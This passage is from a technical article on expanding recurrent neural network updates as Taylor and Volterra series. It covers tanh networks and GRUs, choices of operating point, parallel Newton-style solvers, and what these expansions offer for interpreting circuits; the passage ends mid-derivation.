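# Volterra and Taylor series expansions of nonlinear recurrences

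## Recurrent networks, paths and series with memory

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time. Its only memory of earlier elements is a vector called the hidden state. At each step, the network combines this state with the new input and applies a nonlinear function to get the next state.

A Volterra series writes the output of a system with memory as a sum of terms in single past inputs, products of two past inputs, products of three, and so on. Engineers have used such series since the middle of the twentieth century for devices whose output depends on the history of their input. A recurrent network is such a system, and a Taylor expansion of its update yields the series directly from the weights. Nobody can tell what a trained weight matrix does by looking at it, but a short sum might show which past inputs matter and which of them interact.

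*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces other ways of interpreting recurrent networks back to the early 1990s. Jeffrey Elman plotted how the hidden state moved as a network processed successive words, and Lee Giles and others extracted finite-state machines from trained networks. Around 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. These methods describe the states a network passes through, whereas the series expansion describes how its outputs depend on its inputs.

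### The tanh recurrence and the GRU

The standard recurrent network has the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$. The vector inside the brackets is the preactivation, and tanh acts on each of its entries separately. Near zero, tanh almost exactly equals its argument, and for large positive or negative arguments it flattens out at 1 or −1. "Recurrence" means this update, or more generally any update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$.

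A network with two units and one input number is enough to see it work. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0,$$

and start from $h_0 = 0$. An input of 1 gives the preactivation (1, 0.5) and the state (0.762, 0.462). A second input of 1 gives the preactivation (1.242, 0.930) and the state (0.846, 0.730).

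Many recurrent networks add gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies some other quantity, and the network computes it with the sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, has two of them:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z),$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U x_t + b\big), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

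The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The reset gate $r_t$ scales how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ sets the mix of old state and candidate. (Some texts swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$.) When an entry of $z_t$ is close to 0, that unit keeps its old value almost unchanged, which is how a GRU can hold information over many steps.

### One path per past input

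Without the tanh and the bias, the recurrence is linear: $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. The same equation holds one step earlier, so $A h_{t-2} + B x_{t-1}$ can stand in for $h_{t-1}$, which gives $h_t = B x_t + A B x_{t-1} + A^2 h_{t-2}$. Going on like this back to a starting state of zero,

$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} A^k B\, x_{t-k}.$$

The lag $k$ is the number of steps since the input arrived. Each past input has exactly one term, a path that enters through $B$ and then passes through $A$ once per step. No term contains two inputs, so one can study the effect of each input separately.

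If $A$ and $B$ are the matrices from the two-unit example, the present input reaches the two units with weights (1, 0.5), the input at lag 1 with weights (0.35, 0.5), and the input at lag 2 with weights (0.025, 0.37). So the first unit mostly follows the latest input, while the second retains more of the older ones. A path can also be split into routes through single units. For example, the first unit's lag-1 weight of 0.35 is the sum of 0.5 through the first unit and −0.15 through the second.

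This way of reading a model has had its best-known success in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small transformers with at most two layers, made only of attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the present one, and adds the result to a running sum, the residual stream. A one-layer model of this sort is a product of three factors: embed the tokens, apply the attention layer, convert back to scores for the next token. Multiplying out the product gives a sum,

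$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h P^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

$W_E$ turns a token into a vector, and $W_U$ turns a vector into scores. For head $h$, the pattern $P^h$ holds the weight that each position gives to each earlier one, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that the head applies to the vector it copies. The symbol $\otimes$ pairs a matrix that mixes positions with one that acts on each position's vector. The first term is the direct path from a token to the prediction of the next token, and every other term is a path through one head. With two layers there are also paths through two heads in a row, which correspond to $A^2B$ in the linear recurrence.

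However, the pattern $P^h$ itself depends nonlinearly on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues handled this by running the model once, recording the patterns, and then holding them fixed. The scores are then a linear function of the tokens, and the sum over paths is exact. To measure how much paths of each length contribute, they reran the model several times with these fixed patterns, replacing each head's output with the one saved from the previous rerun and using zeros in the first rerun. Each rerun includes paths one head longer than the last, and the change in the model's loss is the contribution of paths of that length. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads contributed little.

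Part of what mattered was in the frozen component. The model's most interesting mechanism was the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. It works because a first-layer head changes the attention pattern of a second-layer head. An analysis restricted to linear paths would have correctly shown that paths through two heads were unimportant, but would have missed how the model repeats sequences.

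Two more of their observations apply to recurrent networks. First, an exact expansion may not be readable. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded matrix for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Second, they had much less success with the transformer's other layers, the multilayer perceptrons, which apply a nonlinear function to each unit and hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model. A tanh recurrence has a similar nonlinearity at every step. One could freeze it too, by replacing each tanh with the ratio of its output to its preactivation on one particular input sequence. This recovers the paths, but only for that sequence, and because the ratios are fixed, the paths no longer show how one input changes the effect of another.

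### Two steps through a tanh

From a zero state and with zero bias, the state after two steps is

$$h_2 = \tanh\big(W \tanh(U x_1) + U x_2\big).$$

The preactivation of the second step is still a sum of one part from $x_1$ and one part from $x_2$. The outer tanh removes this additivity, because $\tanh(p + q)$ is generally not $\tanh p + \tanh q$. In the two-unit network, an input of 1 at the first step alone gives the state (0.238, 0.405), and an input of 1 at the second step alone gives (0.762, 0.462). These add up to (0.999, 0.867), but the state with both inputs is (0.846, 0.730).

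The first unit falls short of the sum by 0.153, and there is no good way to attribute the shortfall to one input, because each input adds less when the other is present. Adding $x_1$ raises the unit by 0.084 when $x_2$ is present, instead of 0.238 when $x_1$ is alone. Adding $x_2$ when $x_1$ is present raises it by 0.609 instead of 0.762. Describing the network by its inputs therefore requires terms for pairs of inputs, which we can get from Taylor's theorem.

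### Taylor and Volterra series

The Taylor series of a smooth function $f$ around a point $a$ rebuilds the function from its derivatives at that point:

$$f(a + y) = f(a) + f'(a)\,y + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(a)\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{6} f'''(a)\,y^3 + \dots$$

The Taylor series of $\tanh y$ around zero is $y - y^3/3 + 2y^5/15 - \dots$. A function of several variables also has a Taylor series, in which the mixed derivatives multiply products of different variables.

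A single unit with recurrent weight $w$ and input weight 1 shows what this does to a recurrence. Substituting the series for both tanh functions in $h_2 = \tanh(w \tanh x_1 + x_2)$, and dropping everything with more than three input factors, leaves

$$h_2 \approx x_2 + w x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3} x_2^3 - \tfrac{1}{3}(w + w^3)\, x_1^3 - w\, x_1 x_2^2 - w^2 x_1^2 x_2.$$

The first two terms are the paths of the linear recurrence. The next two correct the effect of each input taken alone. The last two are the interaction, and they are negative when both inputs are positive because each input pushes the unit toward the flat part of the tanh, where the other has less effect. With $w = 0.5$ and two equal inputs, the true interaction (the response to both inputs minus the two separate responses) compares with the third-order interaction terms as follows.

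| Size of each input | True interaction | Third-order terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0056 | −0.0060 |
| 0.5 | −0.065 | −0.094 |
| 1.0 | −0.244 | −0.750 |

For small inputs, the two agree to within about 7 percent. For inputs of 1, the third-order terms have the right sign but are three times the right size.

The same procedure works for any number of steps. From a fixed starting state, the state after $t$ steps is an ordinary function of $t$ inputs and has a Taylor series in them. Sorting the terms by how many inputs they multiply, and by how long ago those inputs arrived, turns it into a Volterra series. Dupire and Tissot-Daguette (2023), in *Functional Expansions*, derive the continuous-time series in the same way. They replace the input curve with its values at $N$ evenly spaced moments, write the Taylor series in those $N$ numbers, and let $N$ go to infinity. A discrete-time network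 does not need this limit.

For one input number per step and one output $y_t$, the discrete series up to third order is

$$y_t = k_0 + \sum_{i} k_1(i)\, x_{t-i} + \sum_{i,j} k_2(i,j)\, x_{t-i} x_{t-j} + \sum_{i,j,l} k_3(i,j,l)\, x_{t-i} x_{t-j} x_{t-l} + \dots$$

The sums run over lags from 0 upward, since future inputs cannot affect the present. The order of a term is the number of input factors in it, counting repeats, so $x_{t-1}^2 x_t$ has order three. The coefficients of all terms of order $n$ form the Volterra kernel $k_n$. A truncation keeps the terms up to some order and drops the rest. When the input is a vector, each kernel also needs indices for the input components.

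In the one-unit example, $k_1(0) = 1$ and $k_1(1) = w$. Three third-order entries, $k_3(1,0,0)$, $k_3(0,1,0)$ and $k_3(0,0,1)$, all multiply $x_1 x_2^2$, so only their total, $-w$, affects the output. Boyd, Chua and Desoer (1984), in *Analytical Foundations of Volterra Series*, describe two conventions for dividing this total. A symmetric kernel splits it equally, giving each entry $-w/3$, and a triangular kernel puts all of it in the entry whose lags are in ascending order. They also prove that two convergent series define the same system exactly when their symmetric kernels agree. Therefore, once the point of expansion and the convention are fixed, there is only one set of kernels to interpret.

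The example has no second-order terms because its bias is zero and the series of tanh around zero contains only odd powers. A nonzero bias moves the expansion to a point where tanh has curvature, so second-order terms appear. In a GRU they appear even without a bias, because the update multiplies a gate by a candidate state and both depend on the inputs.

The second-order kernel can show whether a system squares its inputs before or after summing them with decay. Boyd and colleagues work through two small continuous-time examples, which translate easily into discrete time. The first system keeps a decaying sum of its inputs, $s_t = a s_{t-1} + x_t$, and outputs $s_t^2$. Its only kernel is $k_2(i,j) = a^{i+j}$, so every pair of past inputs interacts. The second system squares each input before adding it, $s_t = a s_{t-1} + x_t^2$, and outputs $s_t$. Its only kernel is $a^i$ where the two lags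 are equal and zero everywhere else.

The series is much older than neural networks. In 1887 the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra began to study functions that depend on a whole curve. According to *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (Boyd and Chua, 1985), his work already contains the analogy between ordinary polynomials and finite Volterra series, and the postulate that an input's influence gradually fades with time. Norbert Wiener took up the subject at MIT in the 1940s and 1950s, at first to analyse radar noise in a nonlinear receiver. His lectures there became the book *Nonlinear problems in random theory* (1958), which is associated with a rearranged version of the series whose terms are uncorrelated for random input.

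### Circuits, and two questions

Researchers who study language models usually call a readable account of a mechanism a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of the computational graph, the diagram of every operation that a model performs on a given input. The circuit's nodes are components of the model or features that the model represents, its edges carry information between them, and together they contribute to a particular behaviour. The graph may not contain loops, so a recurrent network has to be drawn unrolled in time, with a separate copy of each unit for each step. In that drawing, a first-order Volterra term is a path from one input to the output, and a higher-order term is a tree in which several inputs merge at one or more tanh functions.

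One branch of this research looks for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that still reproduces a behaviour, and counts the circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a set of test inputs. A truncated series could pass such a test without matching how the network works. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit that suffices on the test inputs may omit backup routes and rare cases, and that a simplified stand-in for a model, such as a truncated series, can produce the same outputs by different internal steps. The series should therefore also be tested by changing something inside the network, such as a weight or a stored state, and checking whether the series predicts the result. The survey lists tracing causal effects from one state to the next as an unsolved problem for recurrent models in general, including recent large ones such as Mamba and RWKV.

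A Volterra series can do this job only if it has few enough terms to read and its low orders suffice. With a memory of 100 lags, a third-order kernel already has a million entries when the input at each step is a single number, before any savings from symmetry, and a sum of a million terms is no more readable than the weights it came from. In the one-unit network, whether the low orders sufficed depended almost entirely on the size of the inputs. In a trained network, it will depend on how far the weights and the data push the preactivations toward the flat ends of the tanh.

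## Expanding one update around an operating point

The Volterra series of a whole sequence comes from expanding a single update and then feeding the result into itself. For the single update, choose a state $h^*$ and an input $x^*$ to expand around. This pair is the operating point, and $a^* = W h^* + U x^* + b$ is the resting preactivation. If the state and input deviate from it by $\delta h_{t-1} = h_{t-1} - h^*$ and $\delta x_t = x_t - x^*$, the preactivation deviates by exactly

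$$\delta a_t = W\,\delta h_{t-1} + U\,\delta x_t.$$

Everything nonlinear happens afterwards, in the tanh, which treats each entry separately. So the ordinary one-variable Taylor series applies entry by entry:

$$h_t = \tanh(a^*) + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\tanh^{(k)}(a^*) \odot (\delta a_t)^{\odot k}.$$

Here $\tanh^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative, and $\odot k$ raises each entry of a vector to the $k$-th power. For a unit whose entry of $a^*$ is zero, the sum converges only if its pre-activation deviates from zero by less than $\pi/2$. If the update maps $h^*$ to itself under the input $x^*$, then $\tanh(a^*) = h^*$, and the sum equals the new deviation $\delta h_t$. At any other operating point, each step also adds the constant $\tanh(a^*) - h^*$.

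The $k=1$ term contains two matrices. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\tanh'(a^*))\,W$ gives the effect of a small change in the previous state, and $\mathrm{diag}(\tanh'(a^*))\,U$ gives the effect of a small change in the input. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, call them the recurrent Jacobian and the input Jacobian.

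The order of a term in this sum is its order within one step. The deviation $\delta h_{t-1}$ is itself a nonlinear function of all earlier inputs, so a term with two factors here can have many more once the earlier steps are substituted.

### Derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid

With $u = \tanh a$ and $s = \sigma(a)$, the first three derivatives are

$$\tanh' = 1-u^2, \qquad \tanh'' = -2u(1-u^2), \qquad \tanh''' = -2(1-u^2)(1-3u^2),$$

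$$\sigma' = s(1-s), \qquad \sigma'' = s(1-s)(1-2s), \qquad \sigma''' = s(1-s)(1-6s+6s^2).$$

| Preactivation | tanh′ | tanh″ | tanh‴ | σ′ | σ″ | σ‴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.786 | −0.727 | −0.565 | 0.235 | −0.058 | −0.096 |
| 2 | 0.071 | −0.136 | 0.253 | 0.105 | −0.080 | 0.039 |

The sigmoid is a stretched and shrunken tanh, $\sigma(a) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(a/2)$, and its higher derivatives are small because each differentiation brings in another factor of one half. Its third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in absolute value, compared with 2 for tanh. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) uses the 1/8 bound to control a Taylor expansion in a proof about a training algorithm.

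### Why an unbiased tanh unit has no pairwise terms

The second derivative of tanh is zero at the origin, so when an unbiased unit is expanded there, its lowest-order interaction has three factors, as in the earlier one-unit example. The same holds for a whole network with zero biases and a zero starting state, because reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every state, so the expansion has no even-order terms.

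Pairwise terms appear quickly away from zero. The curvature $|\tanh''|$ peaks at about 0.77, where $\tanh^2 a = 1/3$ and the preactivation is about 0.66. If two inputs each raise the preactivation by 0.1, their interaction is −0.0020 for a unit resting at zero and −0.0075 for one resting at 0.66, nearly four times as large. If each input raises it by 0.3, the interactions are −0.046 and −0.059. At that size, the three-way terms of the unbiased unit contribute almost as much as the pairwise terms of the biased one, so leaving out interactions because the biases are small is safe only for small signals.

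The peak at 0.66 concerns the absolute size of the interaction. Compared with the first-order effect, the second-order effect continues to grow as the unit saturates, since

$$\frac{\tfrac12\tanh''(a^*)\,(\delta a)^2}{\tanh'(a^*)\,\delta a} = -\tanh(a^*)\,\delta a.$$

The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term is therefore minus the resting output times the deviation in preactivation. For a unit resting at a preactivation of 2, where the output is 0.964, a deviation of 0.5 makes the second-order term almost half the size of the first-order one. Such a unit responds only weakly to small changes in preactivation, and its response is far from linear.

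A steady input can act as a bias. An unbiased unit that receives a steady input of 0.66 rests at the same preactivation as a unit with a bias of 0.66, and it has the same pairwise terms when its input is measured as deviations from 0.66. If the unit is expanded at zero instead, the steady input appears as a factor in three-way terms. Whether an interaction is pairwise or three-way therefore depends on the operating point as well as the network, so anyone reporting "pairwise interactions" has to specify the operating point.

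### Products in a GRU

A GRU has pairwise terms even without biases because its gates multiply other values. Near zero, a gate with preactivation $p$ is approximately $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 p$, so multiplying it by a value $v$ gives $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac14 pv$. The pairwise term $\tfrac14 pv$ appears even though the sigmoid's second derivative is zero at zero, because the second derivative of a product $fg$ contains $2f'g'$ as well as $f''g$ and $fg''$.

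For a whole GRU, let the biases be zero and expand around a zero state and a zero input. Let $p = W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t$ be the preactivation of the update gate and $q = W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t$ that of the reset gate. Writing the update as $h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$ and keeping at most two factors,

$$h_t \approx \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + \tfrac14 W h_{t-1} + \tfrac12 U x_t + \tfrac14\, p \odot \big(U x_t + \tfrac12 W h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}\big) + \tfrac18\, W\big(q \odot h_{t-1}\big).$$

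The first three terms are the linear part. The fourth comes from the update gate and the fifth from the reset gate. In a GRU with one unit, input weights of 1 and a previous state of zero, the expansion reduces to $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 x^2$. An input of 0.5 moves the true unit to 0.288, compared with 0.313 from the second-order formula. An input of −0.5 moves it to −0.174, compared with −0.188 from the formula. An unbiased tanh unit would respond equally strongly in both directions.

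Tanh units and gates also produce different pairwise terms. A tanh unit's term is the square of one weighted sum, $\tfrac12\tanh''(a^*)(\delta a)^2$, and its sign is always opposite to that of the resting preactivation, so the only second-order effect of a unit with a positive resting preactivation is saturation. The update gate multiplies two different weighted sums, one with the weights $W_z$ and $U_z$ and one with the weights of the candidate. This product can have either sign, so one input can amplify another. A network without gates can approximate such a product, since $pv = \tfrac14\big((p+v)^2 - (p-v)^2\big)$, but it needs several biased units.

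### The state-times-input term

The second-order term of a tanh network splits into three parts:

$$\tfrac12\tanh''(a^*) \odot \Big[(W\delta h_{t-1})^{\odot 2} + 2\,(W\delta h_{t-1}) \odot (U\delta x_t) + (U\delta x_t)^{\odot 2}\Big].$$

The outer two come from pure second derivatives. The square of the state part combines inputs that have all arrived before the present step, and the square of the input part combines components of the present input with each other. The middle part comes from the mixed derivative, once with respect to the state and once with respect to the input:

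$$\frac{\partial^2 h_{t,i}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}\,\partial x_{t,k}} = \tanh''(a^*_i)\, W_{ij}\, U_{ik}.$$

For text, the mixed part is the most interesting because it lets earlier words change the effect of the current one. Networks often receive each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere. If the expansion is around a zero input, the pure input terms then involve only one word at a time and correct that word's own effect.

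Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this dependence directly in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They computed the input Jacobian at a state where the network settles, $h^*$, and again at $h^{\mathrm{mod}}$, the state just after a word such as "not" or "extremely", and took the difference. A second-order expansion of a tanh network predicts that difference as

$$\Delta J^{\mathrm{inp}} \approx \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh''(a^*) \odot W(h^{\mathrm{mod}} - h^*)\big)\,U.$$

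The prediction is linear in the state's displacement. Their summary of a trained GRU has the same form, a sum of a few fixed matrices, each multiplied by a number that depends linearly on $h^{\mathrm{mod}} - h^*$. However, they obtained the matrices by regression on the measured Jacobians rather than by differentiating the update twice. The fitted matrices can include some of the effect of higher-order terms, so a good fit does not show that the second derivatives alone would fit as well.

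In a tanh unit, the exact input Jacobian is the unit's row of $U$ times $\tanh'(a)$, which is always positive. The state can make the unit more or less sensitive to an input but cannot reverse its response. A GRU unit can reverse. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, give the recurrent Jacobian of a GRU, which in the present notation is

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(1 - z_t) + \mathrm{diag}\big((\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma'(p)\big) W_z + \mathrm{diag}\big(z_t \odot \tanh'(c)\big)\, W \big(\mathrm{diag}(r_t) + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1} \odot \sigma'(q))\, W_r\big),$$

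where $c$ is the preactivation of the candidate. The first part carries the old state forward, the second acts through the update gate, and the third acts through the candidate and the reset gate. The input Jacobian has an analogous gate part with $U_z$ in place of $W_z$. Its factor $\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}$ changes sign when the old state moves from below the candidate to above it, so the same input can push the unit up in one context and down in another. A tanh network can still reverse its overall output, by changing the relative sensitivity of units that the output weights with opposite signs. This difference may be part of the reason why "not" hardly changed the effect of the next word in the plain tanh network that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained, though they did not test that explanation.

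The mixed term also makes the recurrent Jacobian depend on the input. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that a recurrence linear in its state needs this dependence to learn state tracking, meaning tasks where each input may change a condition that the network has to remember. The simplest example is parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In a test by Danieli and colleagues, single-layer variants of the GRU and the LSTM (long short-term memory, an older gated network) solved parity perfectly, while Mamba2, a recurrence linear in its state, scored 51 percent, about what guessing would give. They attribute the gap to nonlinearity, but the update $h_t = x_t h_{t-1}$, which is linear in the state, computes parity exactly if the inputs are coded as 1 and −1. It requires a multiplier that can be negative, and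 Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. The parity update has only one term, of second order, but over $t$ steps it gives the product of all $t$ inputs, so a low order in one step does not guarantee a low order in the Volterra series.

### Choosing the operating point

The origin is the simplest operating point. The coefficients of the expansion come directly from the weights, and one set covers every input. Expanding there suits networks whose preactivations stay small.

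A fixed point of the update is a better choice if the network spends most of its time near one. The expansion then has no constant term, and the recurrent Jacobian at that point determines how long a small disturbance lasts. But a fixed point is defined for a particular constant input, and a network may have many fixed points. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo analyzed networks with a line of approximate fixed points. To study words like "not", which push the state off that line, they also expanded the update in the input alone, at the state the word had produced.

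Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, expand around a zero state but keep the present input exact. This gives

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad g(x) = f(0, x), \qquad A(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}(0, x).$$

For a tanh network without biases, $g(x) = \tanh(Ux)$ and $A(x) = \mathrm{diag}(\tanh'(Ux))\,W$. In a language model, each word therefore gets one vector, $g(x)$, and one matrix, $A(x)$, which determines how the word transforms the state left by earlier words. The approximation includes every power of the current input and every mixed term with a single factor of the state, but no products of the state with itself. The input can be any size, but the state must be small, and in a working tanh network it often is not. Sun and Lu suggest constraining the weights with penalties and norms to keep the approximation error from growing, which improves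 the approximation by changing the network.

For a network driven by random noise, the update is expanded around the path the network would follow without input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) does this for networks that turn noise into sequences with prescribed statistics. The first-order effect of zero-mean noise averages to zero, so any average effect has to come from the second order. For a tanh unit, this average is $\frac{1}{2}\tanh''(a^*)$ times the variance of the preactivation. The networks in the paper use ReLU, $\max(0, a)$, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at its corner, where it does not exist. The paper instead uses squared first-order effects in units with negative preactivation. This heuristic may identify the right units, but it is not a Taylor term.

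The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ shows how much the choice of operating point matters. Suppose an earlier input of 1 left its state at 0.762, and the next input is either 1 or −1.

| Operating point | Input 1, first order | Input 1, second order | Input −1, first order | Input −1, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1.381 | 1.381 | −0.619 | −0.619 |
| Fixed point for constant input 1 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.485 | −0.275 |
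| Zero state, exact input | 0.922 | 0.875 | −0.602 | −0.555 |
| True value | 0.881 | 0.881 | −0.551 | −0.551 |

Expanding around the fixed point is by far the most accurate choice for the input that the fixed point belongs to. It is the least accurate for the opposite input, where its first-order prediction has the wrong sign. Keeping the input exact gives tolerable results for both. Expanding around the actual previous state and input would match the true value in every column, but only because the expansion's constant term would already be the true value.

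### Relinearising along the trajectory

The running trajectory is nevertheless a useful operating point, because a computer can find it by linearising repeatedly. The motive is speed, since a nonlinear recurrence normally has to run one step at a time, while a linear one can run in parallel. The parallel scan combines two successive linear steps into one, then combines pairs into groups of four, and so on, so a sequence of length $T$ takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds.

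Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, use it in an algorithm called DEER. They treat all the states of a sequence as unknowns in one system of equations, $h_t - f(h_{t-1}, x_t) = 0$ for every $t$, and solve it by Newton's method, which replaces the equations with their tangents at the current guess, solves those, and repeats. If $h^{(i)}$ is the guess in round $i$, the next one satisfies

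$$h_t^{(i+1)} = f\big(h_{t-1}^{(i)}, x_t\big) + J_t^{(i)}\big(h_{t-1}^{(i+1)} - h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $J_t^{(i)}$ is the recurrent Jacobian at the guessed state and the true input. This is a first-order expansion of the update with a separate operating point at every step, and a linear recurrence in the new states.

In their benchmarks, Lim and colleagues started from a guess of all zeros, so the first round is exactly Sun and Lu's recurrence and the later rounds correct its errors. For the one-unit network with three inputs of 1, the first round gives the states 0.762, 0.922 and 0.955. The second gives 0.762, 0.881 and 0.8939, and the true states are 0.762, 0.881 and 0.8938.

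Multiplying Jacobians takes the most computation, which grows with the cube of the number of units. On a sequence of a million steps, Lim and colleagues ran a GRU with a single unit more than 500 times faster than step by step, but with 64 units the speedup was only about 25 percent. Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs*, reduced the computation by keeping only the diagonal of each Jacobian. They also proved that the method reaches the true states in at most $T$ rounds from any starting guess. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) explains that this is because the starting state is known and each round makes at least one more state correct without changing the earlier ones.

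The proof still works if arbitrary finite matrices replace the Jacobians. This is convenient for engineers, but it matters to anyone interpreting the network, because the matrices may contain no information about how the network responds to a change even when the solver reaches the right states.

Danieli and colleagues at Apple applied the method to language models. They changed the GRU and the LSTM so that every matrix acting on the state is diagonal, rather than approximating the Jacobians. This makes the GRU's Jacobian exactly diagonal. Each unit's state then depends on no other unit's past, and other layers mix the units. In their tests, three rounds were enough for both new and trained networks. Their models of about 7 billion parameters reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 9.19 for the GRU and 9.16 for the LSTM, against 9.55 for a transformer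 and 8.62 for Mamba2. Nonlinear recurrences are thus practical at that scale again, and diagonal ones are also much easier to expand, because in a single layer a term for one unit contains no other unit's state. But the more recent M²RNN, whose state is a matrix, still runs sequentially, according to *ParaTTT* (2026).

The number of rounds a network needs depends on whether small disturbances to its state grow or shrink. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate per step at which a small difference between two states grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, a sequence of 30,000 steps took 30,000 rounds, so the parallel method gained nothing. A stable system that estimates the Lorenz state from partial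 measurements took three rounds. Instability also hinders training. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the Jacobians diverge when DEER generates trajectories of systems that are unstable on average. Curvature also affects convergence. A linear system needs one round, and the region of fast convergence shrinks as the Jacobian varies more strongly with the state. In a single tanh unit with recurrent weight $w$, this variation is the second derivative that produces the pairwise terms, and its magnitude is at most $0.77\,w^2$.

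Once the solver has converged, its linear recurrence reproduces every state exactly. As an explanation, it has the same weakness as the frozen attention patterns in a transformer, because its matrices and constants are specific to one input sequence. In the one-unit network with two inputs of 1, the final state is 0.881. If the first input changes to −1, the linear recurrence along the original trajectory predicts that the final state falls by 0.094, but it actually falls by 0.331. Getting the correct value requires solving again for the new sequence, which gives different matrices. The old solution does not specify how the matrices change, because that information is in the second and higher derivatives.

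Since a stable network needs only about $\log T$ rounds, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) describe it as equivalent to a stack of that many linear recurrences, coupled by nonlinearities. This description is fair, and the same stack applies to every input. But the matrices in each layer are nonlinear functions of the states in the layer below. These functions contain the interactions between inputs, so a reader who wants to know which inputs interact still has to expand them.

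## Building the interaction terms across time steps

Substituting the expansion of one update into itself, step after step, soon becomes unmanageable, because every new state contains several powers of the one before. A bookkeeping device keeps the terms sorted. Multiply every input deviation by a small number $\varepsilon$, and write the deviation of the state as a power series in $\varepsilon$:

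$$\delta h_t = \varepsilon\, h_t^{[1]} + \varepsilon^2 h_t^{[2]} + \varepsilon^3 h_t^{[3]} + \dots$$

A product of $n$ inputs has a factor of $\varepsilon^n$, so $h_t^{[n]}$ contains exactly the terms of order $n$. Van Hemmen, Kistler and Thomas (2000), in *Calculation of Volterra kernels for solutions of nonlinear differential equations*, use this method for continuous-time systems such as the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, and the method works the same way for a recurrence.

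### Matching powers

Suppose the operating point is a fixed point and the network starts there. Let $d_k = \tanh^{(k)}(a^*)/k!$ be the Taylor coefficients of the units, and let $J = \mathrm{diag}(d_1)W$ and $B = \mathrm{diag}(d_1)U$ be the recurrent and input Jacobians. The preactivation also splits by order. Its first-order part is $a_t^{[1]} = W h_{t-1}^{[1]} + U\delta x_t$. For every higher order it is just $a_t^{[n]} = W h_{t-1}^{[n]}$, because the present input has only one factor of $\varepsilon$. Both sides of the update must agree for every small $\varepsilon$, so the coefficients of each power must match:

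$$h_t^{[1]} = J h_{t-1}^{[1]} + B\,\delta x_t,$$

$$h_t^{[2]} = J h_{t-1}^{[2]} + d_2 \odot \big(a_t^{[1]}\big)^{\odot 2},$$

$$h_t^{[3]} = J h_{t-1}^{[3]} + 2 d_2 \odot a_t^{[1]} \odot a_t^{[2]} + d_3 \odot \big(a_t^{[1]}\big)^{\odot 3}.$$

Order one is the linear recurrence, with one path per past input. Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, use this linearisation to read off how long a network remembers small signals. (An echo state network is a recurrent network with fixed, usually random, recurrent weights, in which only the output weights are trained.)

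Order two has the same matrix $J$, but its input is now the square of the first-order preactivation. That preactivation is the first-order state with each unit divided by its own $d_1$, so order two is a linear recurrence that receives squares of the order-one response. Order three receives cubes of the order-one response and products of orders one and two. In general,

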